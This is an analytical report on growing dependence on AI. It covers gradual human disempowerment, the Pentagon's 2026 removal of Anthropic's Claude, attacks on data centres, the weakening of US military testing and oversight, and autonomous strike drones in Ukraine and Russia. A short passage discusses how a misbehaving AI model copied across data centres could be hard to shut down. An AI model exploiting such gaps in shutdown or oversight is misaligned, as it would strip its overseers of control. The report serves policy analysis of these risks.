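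Human pilots failed as a fallback in 2009, when the speed sensors on an Air France airliner iced up over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, lost control within minutes, and all 228 people on board died. We can't infer from one crash how fast skills fade in general, but it shows that a person in the cockpit is a poor safeguard without practice at taking over.

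### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related argument about whole societies. They think people could permanently lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power, even if each system did just what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because institutions need people's work. A government funded by taxes on workers has to keep those workers productive. One that relies on human soldiers and police has to worry that they will refuse an order. If AI did the work and the policing, the government would have less reason to care what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

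Competition among companies, as well as states, drives the change. A company that insists on strict human oversight of its AI may lose business to companies that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and workers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train people for it, so the skills start to disappear before the AI can do the work. In the power grid example, withdrawing the AI would start to get harder before the operator had installed it.

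This goes further than lock-in, where the grid operator still weighs the consequences and makes a choice. Kulveit and colleagues expect the people who might choose differently to lose the power to do so. Attempts to help can also backfire. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone by taxing AI profits, people would keep an income but depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

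The US economy still depends heavily on people. According to the paper, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. The decline of human influence is a forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues support with reasoning and historical comparisons. They propose ways to measure it, such as tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

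Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people who felt threatened by AI would organise against it, and that the conflict could slow or even reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate to stop the change, and answer that growing economic power would let companies shape the governments and public opinion that people would need in order to resist. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to assume it will fail. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social processes that will shape the outcome.

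### Could the Pentagon remove Claude?

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop using an AI model that its analysts relied on. On 27 February Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out the products of Anthropic, which would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Anthropic's model, Claude, ran inside Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, cites people familiar with the technology who said analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and similar models to identify possible targets. They said officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

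In mid-July several of the largest defence contractors received a letter about Air Force systems. They had to remove Anthropic's products from software in weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing Pentagon business. About a month later, according to Hindustan Times, the contractors learned that they did not have to remove the products immediately.

The reversal looks like lock-in, but Anthropic's lawsuits against the government could also explain it. Officials could still withdraw the new guidance, depending on how the courts ruled, and officials unsure whether the ban was lawful would have had good reason to postpone an expensive removal. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. On 5 October the Pentagon announced it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

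That was more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, and the reason for the delay is unclear. The BBC's sources said that people in the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. But according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael had said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Both accounts may be partly true if the main Maven system had stopped using Claude but some of its users had not. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, thought the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

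The Pentagon did remove Claude, though, in a little over seven months and during a war. If lock-in means that withdrawal becomes practically impossible, this case is evidence against it. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models instead of going back to working without AI, so the case gives little evidence of how hard it would be to stop using AI altogether.

Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon needed several. Having several makes it easier to drop any one of them, but doesn't preserve the skills people would need if they had to drop them all. One official told Vincent about an order that staff run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. Dependence on AI therefore seems to vary a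 good deal within the Pentagon.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it kept using Anthropic's technology. In April, TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban* relayed a report that the agency was using Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Parts of the NSA lost access to a later version in June, as DiMolfetta reported, but the agency was still testing Mythos after the Air Force changed its order. It tested the model on American military networks and used it to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

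Lock-in is a poor explanation for this. Anthropic introduced Mythos after the ban, so the NSA had not spent years relying on it and letting its other skills decay. A recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament", which expresses fear of a rival, the first of the three pressures. NSA officials also argued that finding and fixing flaws in military systems would be much harder without the model. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check what a secret agency says it needs.

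The agency's need for Mythos may also have strengthened a safeguard, because a supplier that is hard to replace is in a better position to insist on its own rules. The column in The Cipher Brief cites news reports that the White House chief of staff overruled the Pentagon on the NSA's contract with Anthropic. The revised contract reportedly dropped the demand for "any lawful use" and restricted the use of the company's tools on Americans' data.

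### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that the damage caused outages across the region. A month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as military targets, alongside arms manufacturers such as Boeing. It then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, but did not carry out either threat.

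Clancy and Naugle compare data centres to airfields, which concentrate a country's air power in places that an enemy can find and bomb. Cloud computing depends on buildings full of expensive chips, and a cheap long-range drone can hit these buildings. An enemy could also attack their electricity and water supplies, or stir up local opposition to new construction.

A country would struggle to replace a destroyed AI data centre. The newest AI servers use so much electricity and produce so much heat that they need liquid cooling, and older data centres may need major upgrades to house them.

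Data centre owners who fear drones have a reason to install defences that fire automatically, much as navies do on warships. Data centres also make the grid harder to defend. Fitzsimmons pointed out that as the grid expands to keep up with the AI race, adversaries have more to attack. A country could then use AI to defend the power supply that its AI depends on.

Dependence on data centres could also make AI harder to switch off. If a model started to behave dangerously in a data centre shared with banks, hospitals and an army, cutting the power would shut down their systems too. It wouldn't stop the model if the owner had copied it to several countries as a precaution against missiles. However, a company can normally shut down one model without turning off the building, so this matters only if its software controls fail or too many customers depend on the model itself.

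The strikes and outages happened, but their effects on autonomy are still speculation. Clancy and Naugle's model of the competition, which they describe as preliminary, is a diagram of causes and effects with no estimate of how strong each effect is. Owners can also respond to attacks without automating anything, for example by building further from hostile countries or keeping copies of important data elsewhere.

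### Why did flying become safer?

Dependence does not always lead people to tolerate faults. As the world came to rely on air travel over the past half-century, fatal accidents per flight became much rarer, even though traffic multiplied and computers took over much of the flying. American nuclear plants had fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, even as the country drew more of its electricity from them.

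The power grid example suggests one reason, which is that operators have more incentive to fix a technology they can't easily leave, provided a fix exists and they bear enough of the loss themselves. If engineers could cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent by spending $60 million a year on repairs, the repaired system would cost $70 million a year, including $10 million in expected losses from the remaining risk. An operator that could withdraw for $20 million should still withdraw. But an operator that would have to pay $500 million to withdraw should make the repairs, because without them it would face an expected loss of $100 million a year.

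Airlines and nuclear companies also had advantages that AI operators may lack. Crash investigators publish their findings, so every airline can learn from one airline's mistake, whereas armed forces and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep their failures secret. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to inspect their plants, because another accident anywhere would have hurt them all. Airliners stay in service for decades, which gives engineers time to find rare faults, but AI companies replace their models within months.

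Japan's experience with nuclear power shows that a country can withdraw from a technology it depends on. Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from reactors before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but had none running throughout 2014. Instead, it imported fuel for its gas, coal and oil power stations, at great expense. It could do this because it still had those stations and people who knew how to run them.

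In December 2025, the US cyber defence agency and several foreign counterparts advised operators using AI in industrial control systems to keep people responsible for safety and to make sure that a plant can cope if its AI fails. Governments have recognised the problem of dependence while most operators can still avoid it cheaply. But the guidance is only advice, and a rural utility with one IT worker would have to pay for staff to practise running the plant manually as well as for the AI.

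## Has the US military lowered its safeguards?

The Pentagon sharply changed how it talks about AI risk in 2026, and it also changed some of its procedures, mostly to save time. There is little public evidence that it has fielded a weapon it would previously have rejected. The change in language is the easiest of these to check, but it matters least on its own because it may not affect what the military does. Safeguards can also weaken without a formal change, for example when unfilled jobs in a testing office make a rule harder to enforce.

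### The January memo

On 9 January, Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a memo setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Alignment usually means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Hegseth didn't define it or estimate either risk. His comparison may well be right for a chatbot that drafts supply orders, where a mistake would waste a few hours, but it is much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets. The memo covers both. One of its seven "pace-setting projects" gives commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, including "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it).

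Several of the orders in the memo are more specific:

- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- Officials must measure how fast the seven projects deploy their systems, and report the results every month.
- Budget officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.
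- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

Hegseth also ordered contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI. His stated motive is closer to the pursuit of dominance than to fear. He used the word "dominance" six times, never named China, and wrote that the United States must build on its existing lead.

Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers to data sharing", software approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". His wording leaves unclear whether he saw testing itself as a blocker or wanted to remove obstacles to it, as he did for data sharing, which he plainly favours. The end of the list supports the first reading, because "other policies" implies that everything before it also slows fielding. On either reading, he wanted testing to take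 less time, and he didn't explain how much testing a weapon would still need.

Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Scharre worried that commanders would cut tests when they were losing a war, but Hegseth gave this instruction seven weeks before the war with Iran began.

### Did the memo drop human judgment?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently removed" Directive 3000.09's requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. But the memo doesn't mention the directive or human judgment, and a directive stays in force until the Pentagon changes or cancels it. In June, five months after the memo, the AP and Bloomberg News still described the requirement as current policy.

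The claim is wrong on the public text, though it has some basis. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. That could have led to a rewrite of the directive, but the order alone did not revise it. There is also a classified annex that outsiders can't check. Human Rights Watch had itself called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons when the Pentagon revised it in 2023.

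The requirement was also weaker than many people think, including some in the military. In February 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he is "simply wrong". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that a commander can satisfy the rule by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. The Pentagon could therefore field a fully autonomous weapon without changing the policy.

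### When the machine acts first

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on targeting, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and reported on it in June. According to the doctrine, a person currently starts each action and the machine assists. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

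No other official US text from 2026 connects fear of a rival to demand for autonomy so plainly. It is a forecast, though, and doctrine does not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines for AI-assisted decisions but doesn't supply any. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision had taken several years, so the work probably began well before Hegseth's memo.

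Meanwhile, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators in May that the directive itself "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited what adversaries could now do and what the Pentagon had learned in the war with Iran, and he wanted the rules to change more often. Besides the Golden Dome interceptor, he mentioned a machine that hunts for mines in the Strait of Hormuz. A mistake by that machine would probably waste an explosive charge on a rock, whereas a drone that looks for soldiers may kill a farmer. The Pentagon could relax its rules for the mine-hunter without relaxing them for the drone.

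On 5 June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Trump's wording was more careful than Hegseth's. The AP reported that he asked for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Just Security quoted the memo as aiming to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI.

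No new directive seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without announcing it, since the targeting doctrine stayed out of the news for about two months. Congress should know which, because a law passed for the 2024 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

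### Faster approval

Before a unit can run new software, an official has to certify that it is secure enough for the network. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer writing in a personal capacity, says in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that certification routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. To deploy new models within 30 days, the services would have to cut that time by at least two-thirds.

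Some of that time doesn't make anyone safer. Courtney's example is an AI program that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Air Force has certified the program and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers start again, and they don't even have to read the Air Force's results. The services also set their own rules on how large a sample a test needs and which attacks it should simulate. A common standard could save months without making anything less safe. Courtney points out that the Barrier Removal Board doesn't provide one, because it deals with delays one at a time after they arise.

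Hegseth told the head of research and engineering to set up the board. That official is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, so he is responsible for removing barriers and for applying one of them. The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 are Pentagon policy, not law, which suggests that the board could waive them. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, which leaves the decision to the deputy secretary. There is little public information about what the board has waived.

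Congress has made it harder to skip those reviews quietly. The defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, which took effect in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the notice must be unclassified and describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

The same law requires the Pentagon to develop a common method of assessing AI models, but on a far slower timetable than Hegseth's:

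| Requirement | Set by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations of the seven projects | Hegseth | July 2026 |
| Deployment of new AI models | Hegseth | 30 days after public release |
| Common framework for assessing AI models | Congress | June 2027 |
| Assessment of major AI systems already in use | Congress | January 2028 |

A model released in January 2026 could therefore spend nearly two years in service before anyone had to assess it under the new framework, although it would still have to pass the existing checks. "Major" systems are those with at least 500 users a year, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have only a few users.

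### Who is left to check?

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the services' trials of major weapons and reports to Congress. Hegseth said in the order that the work he was cutting was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops.

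In December 2024 the office had issued the Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems. Courtney says the manual requires the government to test a model on data that the contractor did not use for training, because a model can do well on familiar examples and fail on new ones. The services still run their own trials, and the staff cuts don't prove that any weapon missed a trial, but they do leave fewer independent people to notice if a service tests badly. The cuts are poor evidence that rivalry caused them, since Hegseth argued for them mainly on grounds of efficiency.

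Faster delivery doesn't require less testing. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops would get weapons sooner (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use AI. Steckler wants the Pentagon to invest in places to test AI and in teams that attack its systems to find weaknesses.

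The office that teaches the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI is also short of staff. It has been allowed ten staff since 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR article, summarises the GAO's October 2026 review. The reviewers surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2021. The projects included weapons and tools that identify targets or process surveillance. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, as the principles recommend.

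Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Without a similar survey from 2023 or 2024, we also can't tell whether compliance has fallen or was always patchy. The review does show that the Pentagon can keep a safeguard on paper without employing enough people to apply it. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendation to deal with the staff shortage, but had not acted on it by 22 October.

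Hegseth has also required officials to account for delays in using some weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November about weapons that bring down drones near military bases. Whenever someone delays or refuses a request to use one, senior officials must record a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Officials will therefore have more to explain if they delay a request than if they approve it quickly. The memo still requires legal reviews, and many of these weapons, such as radio jammers, need no autonomy. But if the same requirement applied to autonomous guns, it would put pressure on anyone who wanted another month to test one.

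In September, during a campaign to adopt AI faster, the Pentagon added a safeguard for software development. Under a rule that took effect on the 8th, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security, MeriTalk reported. Programmers must also treat AI-written code as unverified, test it about as rigorously as code written by people, and record which models they used. The rule doesn't govern what the finished software may do in battle.

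### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race does its damage before any test begins, when people decide how much danger to accept. Engineers call this limit a risk threshold. If a system exceeds it, someone has to make the system safer before using it.

Khlaaf and West draw on the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to tolerate it. He developed these ideas during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry did not force the United States to abandon strict limits. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety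 organisations now use a supposed race with China to justify setting the limits themselves. They say these groups have also loosened the meanings of terms such as "safety" and "red-teaming", which makes their products look as if they meet military standards.

A strict limit restricts how often a protective function can fail when needed, such as a drone's ability to break off its attack if a civilian appears. Engineers grade these functions on four standard levels. At the lowest, the function fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, and at the highest between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. If drones had to break off 10,000 attacks, that would mean 100 to 1,000 failures at the lowest level and at most one at the highest. Khlaaf and West complain that general tests of an AI model can't produce such a figure, because it depends on the particular weapon and where an army uses it. Aviation regulators,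 similarly, certify a specific design of aircraft rather than vehicles in general.

Hegseth's memo came out after their paper and fits it well. He ordered measurements of speed and use, but set no failure rate that would keep a system out of service. Directive 3000.09 has never set one either. It requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but doesn't say how low these must be. Nobody can therefore show from the documents that the military has lowered its standard.

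Starr's example is also limited because his figure was for civilian power stations. A country may demand very safe reactors near its own towns and still build weapons to a lower standard. Khlaaf and West also separate alignment from safety too sharply. A drone that ignores an order to stop is both misaligned and dangerous, and a test for one problem may reveal the other. They make a good case that the Pentagon needs explicit limits, but they don't identify a weapon that it approved under a weaker standard.

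### Fifty-five billion dollars

The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields drones and other uncrewed systems, from $225 million in the 2026 fiscal year to about $55 billion in 2027. That is roughly 240 times as much, and almost 4 per cent of Trump's total defence request of $1.5 trillion. Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired a hearing on 19 May, said there that the Pentagon was adding AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 was designed to handle.

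A bigger budget doesn't by itself lower safeguards, and some of the money could pay for trials. But if the group received the full amount, a central test office with half its former staff would have many more weapons to oversee. The group may receive less, because in early December the special budget procedure that could have funded part of Trump's defence request no longer appeared viable, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

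Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command is also still a plan. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's organisers want to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October. They hope Congress will give it power to buy its own weapons, but wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Trump can create the command without new legislation, but that the Senate must confirm its four-star commander.

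How the Pentagon plans to choose weapons may matter more for safety than the command itself. In an open letter of 19 October, the organisers, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that the Pentagon would choose which systems to buy in quantity based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They promised not to declare any system ready "on paper". This could well improve testing, because soldiers who will have to rely on a drone are good judges of whether it crashes, loses its signal or breaks in the rain.

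But a competition to hit the most targets won't measure how often a drone would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, unless the organisers include ambulances and penalise the mistake. If combat is part of the test, people in the war zone will be the first to encounter the rare faults. The testers may not be very independent either. National Law Review expects the office that promotes uncrewed systems to run the tests during development, and a task force that deploys them to run the operational tests.

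On 1 October the Army's acting secretary also ordered it to speed up the fielding of several systems, including autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, by the 2028 fiscal year. A deadline led the Osprey's managers to skip tests, and it is not yet clear whether the Army will skip tests too.

### Have the weapons changed?

As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon that it had. Some projects under development could eventually produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build armed jet skis that steer themselves.

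Officials say that people remain in charge. Trump told Time magazine in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, Good Morning America (2026) reported. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But the official's statement is true only if the automatic guns that defend American warships don't count as AI, or if shooting down a missile isn't a critical decision.

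Steckler's study is better evidence than the promises because it examines what the forces can actually do. He interviewed experts in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities and, taking autonomous drones as his example, identified eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI. These include entrenched habits, slow budgets and procedures, a weakened manufacturing base and a shortage of alternatives to Chinese parts. Most military AI in use is narrow software that helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. It has greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran, but drones still need a lot of help from their pilots.

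The GAO found a similar lag in weapons generally. In July, six months after Hegseth declared that "speed wins", GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and that some of its most expensive programmes were postponing milestones. It proposed requiring mature technology from the start, since immature technology causes delays later. On that view, officials who want speed should require more proof at the beginning of a programme that the technology works.

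Little of this slowness comes from caution. If an autonomous drone is late because its motors come from China, the delay protects civilians only until another factory starts making them. Steckler expects a full-scale war with a country such as China to remove most of the obstacles, because political leaders would pay for more research and shorten the reviews. Some technical and industrial problems would remain, and the forces would still have to redesign their training and supply lines. They would have to do this quickly, with whatever testing staff they had kept in peacetime.

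## Do other armed forces show the same pattern?

Jake Steckler expected a full-scale war to remove most of the obstacles that slow military AI in peacetime. Ukraine and Russia have fought such a war since February 2022. If danger makes armies hand decisions to machines and drop safeguards, the evidence should be strongest in that war.

### Why pilots lose their drones

A pilot flies a small attack drone by radio, sending commands and receiving video. A jammer breaks this link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target gains an advantage as the drone approaches. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres away, 20 times closer. If the two transmitters are equally powerful and nothing blocks either signal, the noise reaches the drone 20² = 400 times as strong as the commands.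 Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. Satellite links may fail then too. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the Hornet, a drone that can lose its Starlink connection in a steep dive.

Ukrainian engineers deal with this by adding a small module to the drone, sometimes just a camera and a chip, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. The pilot finds a target and marks it. The software tracks the marked object from one camera image to the next and steers towards it, so the drone can finish the attack after the link fails. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both armies now use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

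Armed forces can respond to jamming without making drones autonomous. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. It also uses networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Both methods keep the pilot in control, though a cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly.

### What the guidance is worth

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its TFL-1 module, which costs from $150, multiplies the hit rate by two to five and adds 10–20 per cent to the cost of a drone.

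Suppose a drone costs $1,000, the module adds $150, and 15 per cent of drones hit without it:

| | Cost per drone | Hit rate | Drones used per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | $1,000 | 15% | 6.7 | $6,667 |
| Module, lowest claim | $1,150 | 30% | 3.3 | $3,833 |
| Module, highest claim | $1,150 | 75% | 1.3 | $1,533 |

On these numbers, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The enemy's jammers would give an army enough reason to buy it at that price even if the enemy had no AI, so these purchases are poor evidence that fear of a rival's AI drives autonomy.

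The people who supplied the hit rates mostly make, sell or use the drones. Hits are also not very precise, according to CSIS, which notes that Ukrainian forces expect a drone to arrive within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A drone that hits more often may therefore still endanger people near the target.

In 2024 Ukraine began to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. It's hard to judge the size of that increase without the starting number.

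Ukraine also wants autonomy because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS describes removing soldiers from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central objective. Self-guiding drones also require less skill, and a soldier can learn to use one in 30 minutes to a day.

### What the operator still decides

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. In August 2026, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that humans remained significantly involved in all the systems then in use, especially in choosing the target. The defence ministry likewise says that a person decides when to use the technology.

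That can mean an operator marks one truck on a screen, or sends a drone to an area and leaves the software to find a truck. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, said an operator could use the second method when contact is lost. He still thought complete autonomy had serious limits, because an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

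Ukraine has gone further in trials. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said Kyiv had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight in an earlier trial, around mid-2024. If that is true, Ukraine used such a weapon months before Bondar said nobody had deployed one. Neither account shows that Ukraine uses these weapons routinely.

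Ukraine has kept testing during the war. In September the ministry ran trials in which each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Like the Pentagon's planned competitions, such trials can measure how often drones hit but not how often they would pick the wrong target.

### The drones with no antennas

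On 6 July 2026 about half a dozen small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The software on one of them selected a target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone instead struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

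Hindustan Times and Tom's Hardware both rely on a New York Times investigation, which drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage. The evidence is unusually good for a claim about autonomy. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Two contained an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer with prices starting at $249, so the specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code that specified which objects to attack. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

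People chose the petrol station and the software chose to aim at the tanks, so how autonomous the drone was depends partly on which of these counts as the target. The drone had no antenna, so it lacked a basic safeguard, an operator who could call it off. It also couldn't send an operator a request for input, which is one of the two fallbacks in Directive 3000.09. Russia had begun AI-guided test flights of this model, the Molniya, only in May.

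Rob Lee, an American military analyst, said in December that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and larger Geran drones against Kyiv, although automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*). *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that after a five-hour drone attack on Kyiv on 2 December, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, said that drones forced off course now strike wherever they happen to be. If he is right, Russian designers would rather hit something at random than let an attack fail. The deaths that day are not evidence for his claim, though, because Ukraine's air force recorded both direct hits and falling debris in the city.

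Russia's choices can be explained without pressure from Ukrainian AI. Lee says that long-range strikes matter more to Moscow because its army is advancing more slowly, and that the risk of harming foreign diplomats now deters it less. Older weapons were also killing civilians. Infokava's *Russian daytime jet-drone attack on Kyiv kills 10, damages German embassy* reports that a missile hit a bus station in Kharkiv on the same day and killed six people. A government that accepts civilian deaths from its missiles has little reason to hold back drones that make mistakes.

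### Twenty seconds per name

Israel's best-known military AI systems are used to help select targets, long before anyone launches a weapon. In Gaza, a system called the Gospel recommended buildings to attack and another, Lavender, recommended people. A human approved each target, but how much checking this involved is disputed.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The Israeli army then gave officers broad permission to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

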